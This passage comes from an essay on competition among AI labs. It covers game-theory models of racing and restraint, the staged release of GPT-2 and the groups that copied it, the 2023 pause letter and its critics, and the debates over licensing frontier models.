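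The 2013 model assumes one finish line and one choice of safety level. Real labs release a series of models, and a lab that sells an unreliable product may lose customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that being first is not always an advantage, since followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

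### When restraint pays

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, asked what would make a profit-seeking lab hold back. They assign a value to each of four outcomes for the lab: *a* if it and its rival both develop responsibly, *b* if only the lab does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. If the lab thinks its rival will be responsible with probability *p*, it can expect to do better by holding back when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

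Suppose two labs each get a = 3 if both act responsibly and d = 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets c = 4 and the responsible lab gets b = 0. Each lab does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because a lab would cut corners even if it were certain that its rival would not. Now suppose that lawsuits or lost customers reduce c from 4 to 2. A lab now does best by being responsible if its rival is too, and restraint is the better choice when p, the probability that the rival will be responsible, is above one half. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may settle for hares if they doubt one another. If the responsible lab also loses less when its rival cuts corners, so that b rises to 0.5, p only has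 to be above one third.

Labs are therefore more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, if they do better when everyone is careful or when they alone are, or if they gain less from being careless, whether alone or along with everyone else. Askell and colleagues think that regulation and liability explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Some companies later wrote clauses into their safety commitments that let them match less careful rivals, which reduces what a lab loses by being careful when others aren't. The 1939 fission plan lacked trust, among other things, because the French physicists thought the Americans were already publishing.

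"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, joint safety research, more outside oversight, and rewards or penalties tied to safety standards. It acknowledges that treating restraint as all or nothing is too simple, since a lab may cut corners without meaning to, and a vague agreement leaves room to argue over whether anyone broke it. Being able to respond to a breach later helps sustain restraint, but labs may not get that chance if one sudden advance could decide the race.

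### Openness and secrecy

Bostrom applied the race argument to publishing in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that making an advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work once the rest is finished. A lab with a year's lead can do that work, but a lab in a tight race would lose its lead to a less careful one by doing it. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower. A larger field is also more likely to include a team willing to go ahead without safeguards.

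Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, and thought openness about code and science was probably beneficial in the short and medium term. Such openness would also make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for existing.

Gan (2026) reaches a different result for complete openness in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models labs that all publish their capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so there is no prize for speed, and each lab's research raises the danger at every lab, including its own. The labs then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Unlike Bostrom's tight race, Gan's has no winner. Actual releases are closer to Bostrom's case because labs publish late and keep some research private.

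Gan also estimates that, without a shared rule, three competing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. The inputs come partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

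In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh revise the 2013 result on information. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. In one set of examples, where safety research moves at half the top speed of development, permanent pacing cannot hold if the effective disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 1, racing regardless of the danger is no longer stable.

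The middle range resembles the Stag Hunt. When the firms start level, each would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing too. If capability is already far enough ahead of safety, however, even firms following the pacing strategy race, because they would lose too much by waiting.

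In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm can speed up privately and build a lead before its rival notices, so in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the rival notices soon enough. The teams in the 2013 model choose once, so they can use information only to work out when skimping on safety is worthwhile. Firms that can change course later can also use it to detect a rival's cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a case for outside evaluators who track progress inside the labs.

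Some newer work concerns countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two rival states to a moratorium on superintelligence, depending on how large the leader's advantage is, how much winning is worth and how uncertain the outcome is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two players, and treats them as identical, although the actual race may include private companies and smaller states.

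In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, all firms know the risk and have the same stakes in it, so they can't disagree about the danger. A lab that believes the risk is low may keep racing even when its rivals see strong reasons to stop. Changing the payoffs will restrain that lab only if the change is large enough to outweigh its belief.

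## GPT-2 and the first release norm, 2019 to 2022

### From openness to caution

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and their co-founders launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) interpreted this as a reaction against published research that is "ultimately guided by commercial interests". The founders also saw openness as a safety measure. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (Shevlane, 2022), an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes an early exchange in which a journalist asked whether freely available AI would empower a Dr Evil. Altman replied that many AIs in many hands would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check, whereas nobody could counter a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

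OpenAI began to back away from its commitment to openness in 2018. That year it cut a line about openly sharing its "plans and capabilities" from the mission statement in its official filings, as the programmer Simon Willison later noticed. OpenAI wrote in its new charter that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Some of its staff had just written a report with academics from Oxford and Cambridge on malicious uses of AI. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons, but warned that others often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks.

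### What OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. When given the opening of a fake news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced several more paragraphs, including an explanation of the unicorns from a fictional biologist from La Paz. It often took a few tries to get a good result, and the text sometimes contained errors such as fires burning under water.

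OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news, impersonation, spam and abusive social media posts among the feared uses. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it might be wrong and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

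A senior OpenAI employee gave Shevlane further reasons for the decision. Colleagues who had tried the model in 2018 had urged him not to release it before the November midterm elections. In January 2019 he saw Google researchers list "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system, and he wanted OpenAI to frame the subject before Google did. The decision was also partly symbolic, since he thought publication habits would take years to change and the field needed to start changing them before models became dangerous.

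In May OpenAI announced that it would publish the models one size at a time and study the effects of each. It also shared the larger ones privately with selected partners. (It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them.)

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Larger versions might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
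| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| 20 August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size copy |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the previous size, with no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2 could deceive people. In a Cornell study that OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. By November, Cornell's readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write white supremacist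 or jihadist propaganda.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered that rate too low to rely on. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human articles, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones.

OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no instances of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. This was reassuring about GPT-2, but it didn't show whether the delay had prevented anything, because the smaller versions had been public for months without known harm.

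### Objections and replies

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had briefed journalists on GPT-2 before it let other scientists examine the model, and it was about to raise money from investors. By calling GPT-2 dangerously new, OpenAI was also claiming a breakthrough, but critics thought the model was ordinary progress. One joked that it beat the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, "so it's dangerous now". Others thought its output was too unreliable to be much use to propagandists.

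Scientists also objected to losing access. OpenAI named only four outside research groups as partners, and everyone else had to wait for the public releases. The scientists argued that secrecy would leave the model's dangers unexplored, because researchers normally learn what a model can do by having many people test it. Jeremy Howard set out the case for publishing in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI had decided correctly. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* also called for release. The magazine then ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

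OpenAI's policy staff answered that AI researchers could help detect fake text but knew little about how someone might use such text to topple a government, so OpenAI also consulted disinformation experts. Another researcher doubted that access always leads to a defence, arguing that universal access to early nuclear technology would not have produced a defence against nuclear weapons. Shevlane partly sympathises with both sides. He thinks critics put too much faith in technical fixes, but that OpenAI weakened its own policy by giving researchers so little access, because several of the researchers it shut out built copies of GPT-2.

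### Who copied GPT-2 and who published

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took about two months to build Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but specialised in fake news. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Zellers thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because defenders needed them to build detectors. Even so, in May 2019 he published only the smaller generators, along with the training code, so as not to "rub people the wrong way". When researchers emailed him to ask for the largest, he looked up their names on the internet before sending it. He published the largest model in September, when other large models were already available.

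Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 of computing power that Google gave him free. He distrusted authority and thought OpenAI was hoarding information. By the next day he had a call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, who told him more about Russian disinformation. Leahy was still inclined to publish after the call.

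Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then argued to Leahy that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that developers of far more dangerous systems would one day need to be able to take their time without ridicule or pressure from rivals. Leahy agreed at once, since he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm. His copy of GPT-2 was also much weaker than the original, so withholding it mattered mainly as an example.

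Two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the first comparable model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues wrote that they wanted others to be able to build on the model, and that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. They had used $500,000 of free Google computing, but most of it went on nine further attempts that were worse than their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. The students had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and got no reply, so nobody at OpenAI made the case to them that Clark had made to Leahy.

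In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users choose a style, such as that of a conspiracy-theory forum. Salesforce's researchers argued that openness would help people combat misuse and that scientists cannot be expected to police themselves. They didn't contact OpenAI's policy team either.

Other companies followed OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, which was committed to open source, released nothing larger than OpenAI had. AI21 Labs did the same out of respect for colleagues, although it thought they exaggerated the danger of fake news. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights, which a senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Microsoft withheld a model twice that size in early 2020. Shevlane considers staged release a partial success that delayed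 public access to a comparable model by four to seven months.

### Attempts to generalise the norm

OpenAI wanted other labs to adopt a common process and worked on one with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. In March 2019 the two organizations hosted a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing. The guests did not agree, though one left keen to add such a check to their lab's review.

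The partnership later drafted questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they might regret a publication a year later. Salesforce used these questions before releasing CTRL and presented the exercise as a way to bring in values from across society. Shevlane found that the company had consulted only a few of the partnership's staff, under confidentiality agreements, and none of its member organisations. The staff did not recommend the release, and Salesforce never published its answers. The process may have improved the company's thinking, but outsiders could not judge whether it had.

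*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear that the developer would deny them access next time. The board would have addressed the complaint that OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, but developers' participation would still have been voluntary.

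OpenAI took a different approach with its next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and needed over 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 and in June began to offer it through an application programming interface (API), which let approved developers build it into their own software under OpenAI's supervision. Shevlane later called this kind of arrangement "structured access". It eased the conflict between studying a model and keeping it secret, because researchers could experiment with the model without having a copy, although they couldn't examine the weights.

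Structured access works only while nobody publishes an equivalent model that people can run without supervision. GPT-3's size helped prevent this. The senior employee expected the advantage to last "a year, at best", but in February 2022, almost two years after GPT-3 appeared, no open model of its size existed.

The arrangement also suited OpenAI's business. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, and a company can charge for a model only if it controls access to it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* recounts that some observers noticed AI companies became secretive just as their models became worth money.

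### OpenAI and Anthropic separate

In late 2020 several safety researchers left OpenAI and later founded Anthropic. Its founders included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people credited on the original GPT-2 announcement. Shevlane noted in 2022 that they had not publicly criticised OpenAI, but that many onlookers thought commercial pressure had driven them out and pointed to the GPT-3 API.

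One safety argument against the API was that a product needs publicity, which OpenAI's researchers had tried to avoid. They had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it dull to avoid encouraging others to build larger models. Then early customers posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing software, and interest surged in July 2020.

Anthropic also kept its weights private and later sold access to its models. Its founders may have disagreed with OpenAI about leadership or commercial direction, but they did not leave the company to make models more open.

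### EleutherAI and the open models of 2022

Leahy, by contrast, started EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020. It began as an online chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, later told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the model's capabilities, limitations and biases.

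Leahy was still worried. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had done "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever" by showing how much could be gained from scale alone. But now that such models existed, he wanted researchers without large budgets to be able to study their internals and learn how to control their successors. He told VentureBeat that the price of convincing machine-written content would keep falling whether or not his group released a model.

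EleutherAI reasoned that the top 1% of dangerous actors probably do more than 99% of the damage. It also pointed to models that companies and institutes in America, China and South Korea had already trained. If the worst actors are rich enough to train their own, withholding a model stops only the people who would study it or do minor harm with it. The argument is fairly strong for propaganda, which governments can pay for, but much weaker for a capability that would let a poor individual do catastrophic harm, because that person could not have trained the model alone.

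The group still needed computing power, and Google's free programme was too small for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner moving into cloud computing, offered its hardware in return for help testing it. EleutherAI published GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) described large language models as still "things people train and publish about, but do not actually release". The developers believed that their model was the largest of its type ever made public and that the next largest had 13 billion parameters.

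Larger models soon followed. In May 2022 Meta published a family of models called OPT. The largest had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, and researchers could apply for access to it. BLOOM, which EleutherAI members had contributed to, was released in July with 176 billion parameters. Anyone could download it under a licence that forbade certain harmful uses.

Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, but its weights leaked, which left Stability AI little time to study the effects of the hosted version. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's technical report on the GPT-2 release, writes that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. From 2023, Meta's Llama models brought open weights to a much larger public.

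### Why staged release did not last

The norm failed because a few refusals were enough to defeat it, an example of the unilateralist's curse, and too many people were in a position to refuse. The papers at one leading AI conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, which had no common funder to enforce restraint as biologists had in 1974. Disagreement alone did not defeat the norm, since Zellers and AI21 thought OpenAI had misjudged the danger but still held back their largest models for a time, and Leahy changed his mind after hearing an argument he accepted.

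GPT-2 was copied quickly more because copying was cheap than because researchers disagreed about releasing it. Shevlane puts the computing cost of a copy at $25,000 to $50,000, which a student with a sponsor could afford. Researchers were just as divided over GPT-3, yet open developers took about two years to match its size. The API may account for part of the difference, since people who could pay to use GPT-3 had less reason to copy it.

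Commercial interest made GPT-2 even cheaper to copy. Grover, CTRL and the models by Leahy and the Brown students all ran on Google's cloud hardware. Gokaslan thought Google wanted to show that its chips were the easiest way to train large models, and its staff asked him to publish quietly. Google might have delayed all four projects by refusing to let them use its hardware, although Gokaslan said he could have found computing power elsewhere. Companies with a model to sell, however, had a commercial interest in secrecy. By 2022 the closed labs no longer promised to publish their best models eventually, and most open developers released theirs without waiting to study a smaller version first.

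Critics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower frontier development. 吕 (2026) reports in *保安全还是保速度？* ("Safety or speed?") that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk, responded by recalling that Amodei had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous. LeCun said he had laughed at the idea then and that everyone should laugh now.

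He was right that GPT-2 proved fairly harmless. By 2024 anyone could train an equivalent for about $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Looking back that year, Clark compared OpenAI's decision to the problem of an investor who can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the timing right. But a mistake about GPT-2 is poor evidence about systems seven years more advanced, and OpenAI had said from the start that it was unsure. The senior OpenAI employee had also expected the ridicule. He told Shevlane that the field had to change its publication norms while doing so would still "seem like a big joke", because otherwise it would not be ready when those norms mattered.

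## The pause letter and its critics, 2023

By 2023 the debate had moved from whether to publish a finished model, which OpenAI and its critics had argued about in 2019, to whether companies should train the next one. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated eight days later, called on all labs to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology.

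### The letter and the labs' response

The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that labs followed them. The institute also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm. It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

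More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, according to Kahn (2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two men who had helped make open models available: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy, who by then ran the lab Conjecture. The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell also signed, after advising on the draft. The institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were fake, because the letter leaked before its launch and pranksters added names.

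No executive of a major AI company signed the pause letter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) suggested that the labs would like a pause but felt they had to keep up with competitors, so a joint commitment would relieve the pressure. This is the Stag Hunt again, and cooperation requires that each lab can see what the others are doing. The institute proposed measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it, but the letter did not explain how anyone would check that figure inside a private data centre.

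The institute cited the biologists' pause of the 1970s as a precedent, but the AI labs had no common funder to enforce one.

No lab announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed with parts of the letter but that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", Business Insider reported. He added that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's terms for a while, but only because of its own schedule. It was also building other things on top of GPT-4, and Altman said these had safety issues that the letter left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk was reportedly backing a ChatGPT competitor.

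### What the signatories wanted

Most of the early signatories who explained why they signed had not expected a pause. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of them for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Another signatory had not read all of it.

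Some signatories of the pause letter signed it to get attention, though they had different audiences in mind. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted the public to hear that experts were worried. Gary Marcus, another signatory, told a Senate hearing that he took the letter "spiritually not literally", CIO Dive reported.

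A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic outlook. They worried about propaganda, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poor countries, a standard concern of AI ethics researchers. All of them wanted some regulation. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop its work, but the software researcher James Koppel thought no system stronger than GPT-4 was safe to develop.

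The sample is small and skewed. Struckman and Kupiec contacted the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, plus nearly every early signatory at MIT, and about a quarter replied. Their replies do not show what the tens of thousands of other signatories thought, but they do show that a signature was not a reliable sign of belief in extinction risk, or even in the pause.

### The ethics researchers' reply

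The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with the letter's call for watermarks and its view that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI, but they thought its "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points.

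Critics of the letter named three harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was gathering in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes products sound more capable than they are, so users trust them too readily, and that it shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

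Gebru and her co-authors also rejected the idea that the choice was between faster and slower AI development. They saw the race as business decisions made for profit, which the law could change. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants under automated surveillance, to have a say, and did not want to leave the matter to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money.

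The critics' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was somewhat overstated, since the letter warned of propaganda and job losses and called for audits and liability. But it did not mention data workers or artists, and its one concrete demand, the pause, would not have helped them.

The views of Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whom the letter also cited, do not fit either side's account of the dispute very well. She agreed with some of the letter but not with how it used her work. She had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, so AI did not need human-level intelligence to make a catastrophe more likely.

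The letter's defenders answered their critics in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. Some critics suspected that Elon Musk, a major donor to the institute, wanted to slow OpenAI down. Tegmark called this "hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought it sensible to plan for unlikely events with devastating consequences. The institute listed its work on present harms, including support for the EU's AI Act, and denied that short-term and long-term concerns were mutually exclusive.

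A single legal audit requirement can cover both bias and bioweapons. The ethics researchers were complaining about attention, which is harder to share between the two. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

A voluntary pause depended on the labs, which had declined for reasons that had little to do with Gebru's, so the quarrel did not defeat the pause. The quarrel may have kept the two groups from campaigning together for the measures they both wanted, though the Center for AI Safety soon endorsed several proposals from ethics organisations, including one that people should be able to override harmful automated decisions.

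### Measuring the gap

Two later studies tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are as research fields. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant results, and mapped who had written papers with whom. In that map, 83.1% of links were within one field. The share fell to 71.2% when they linked papers by shared authors, because a few people publish with both groups.

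Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between researchers, with each step linking two co-authors. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the separation is real but moderate.

The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the share was still 86.4% with shuffled labels. Nearly all of this concentration comes from the structure of academic networks, where a few prolific authors connect everybody, rather than from the divide.

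Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from safety research, including preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had left out. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two. They classified the 95.4% that scored low on both measures as disengaged.

Open hostility was rare. About 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, compared with 0.3% of safety papers. Safety researchers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without examining them. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

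The scores are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model began at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, a procedure that favors the model.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance, and researchers who write about both fields largely agree that competition undermines precautions. Safety researchers mostly ask how someone might misuse an open-weight model, while ethics researchers ask who is accountable for it and who controls access, so they can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same release. Neither study shows that the events of 2023 caused the separation between the fields.

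### The statement that lab leaders signed

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence, 22-word statement urging the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. Hinton had recently left Google to speak freely about the risks.

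Hendrycks kept the Center for AI Safety's statement short to unite people who disagreed about particular risks or remedies, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* page gives another purpose, to create common knowledge that many experts take the danger seriously. Experts who worry privately may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a list of 350 names shows them that others share their concern.

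The lab leaders probably signed the one-sentence May statement, and not the pause letter, because the statement did not call for anyone to stop anything. A lab that stopped training in March would have risked its position unless its rivals stopped too. The May statement was also compatible with each lab's strategy, including Anthropic's, since a company can believe that AI might kill everyone and that it should therefore be the one to build it. Hassabis later said he had thought long and hard about signing, and would have liked a sentence on AI's benefits.

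Critics saw a commercial motive behind the statement. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that apocalyptic warnings helped Altman market his product by making it sound powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the statement was linked to the executives' calls for regulation; social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then been included in discussions about them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute Gebru founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. A commercial motive does not explain the support of Hinton, who had just given up a job at one of the companies. But the critics were right that an executive could sign the statement and carry on as before.

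### Whether to license frontier models

The agreement ended when the first detailed proposal appeared. Altman had told a Senate committee on 16 May that the government should license the most powerful models. In July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and policy institutes published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what labs were doing, and means of enforcing compliance, including a licence that developers would need before training or deploying a frontier model. Markus Anderljung, a lead author, thought licensing was probably necessary but said the group had made the recommendations less definite so that everyone could sign.

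Nobody from Anthropic put their name on the paper. A source at the company told Time that it had agreed internally that it was too early to discuss licensing. The source said Anthropic stayed off the paper because it emphasised licences over alternatives such as tort liability, which lets victims sue. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called licensing "bad policy". Liability lets companies decide how to be careful, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

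Other opponents worried more about licensing than about timing. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thought licences would concentrate the industry and harm innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that stopping unlicensed training would require "Orwellian" surveillance, and doubted that China would follow the same rules.

Jeremy Howard, who had argued for publishing in the GPT-2 dispute, gave the fullest case against it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. He argues that a regulator who insists on safety will therefore let the public reach such models only through a restricted service like ChatGPT. People inside the company can still modify the full model, study its weights and use it to build a better one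 sooner.

Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, this gap could make a few companies stronger than any state. He expects that anyone who wants power will then try to steal the weights, spend perhaps $100 million on training a rival, or get onto the licensing board, which he sees as open to regulatory capture. He also thinks enforcement would fail without monitoring personal computers, because volunteers could pool their machines over the internet to train a large model.

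Howard would regulate uses of AI instead. Anyone who causes harm with a model would be liable, and anyone who connects AI to sensitive equipment would have to disclose it and sometimes pass a safety check. If a desktop DNA printer could make a pathogen, he would secure such printers, which he considers a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers.

Howard's argument uses his opponents' premise well, since the more powerful AI becomes, the worse it is to leave it with a few firms. But a more powerful model is also more dangerous if a malicious person has a full copy. Howard replies that most people would use it to create and protect. That works only if defenders can keep up, and a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a virus. He also argues that developing a model cannot itself be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is hard to reconcile with his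 warning that thieves will copy the weights.

In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest new models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, but did not require them to get permission. Anthropic's absence from the paper meant that the labs worried about AI risk did not jointly support licensing. Their joint support probably would not have been enough, since Congress passed no frontier AI law of any kind that year.

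### The OpenAI board

If a lab risks nothing by signing a statement, outsiders need another way to tell whether it intends to be careful. In *Decoding Intentions*, published by a Georgetown University research centre in October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner recommended looking for costly signals, meaning promises or actions that the sender would lose something by abandoning. Toner also sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI.

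Their paper compared how two labs had launched their chatbots. OpenAI had published a long account of GPT-4's dangers, which they counted as a costly signal of its concern for safety. But they thought the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed this signal by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. They considered this a costly signal of restraint and a way to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused.

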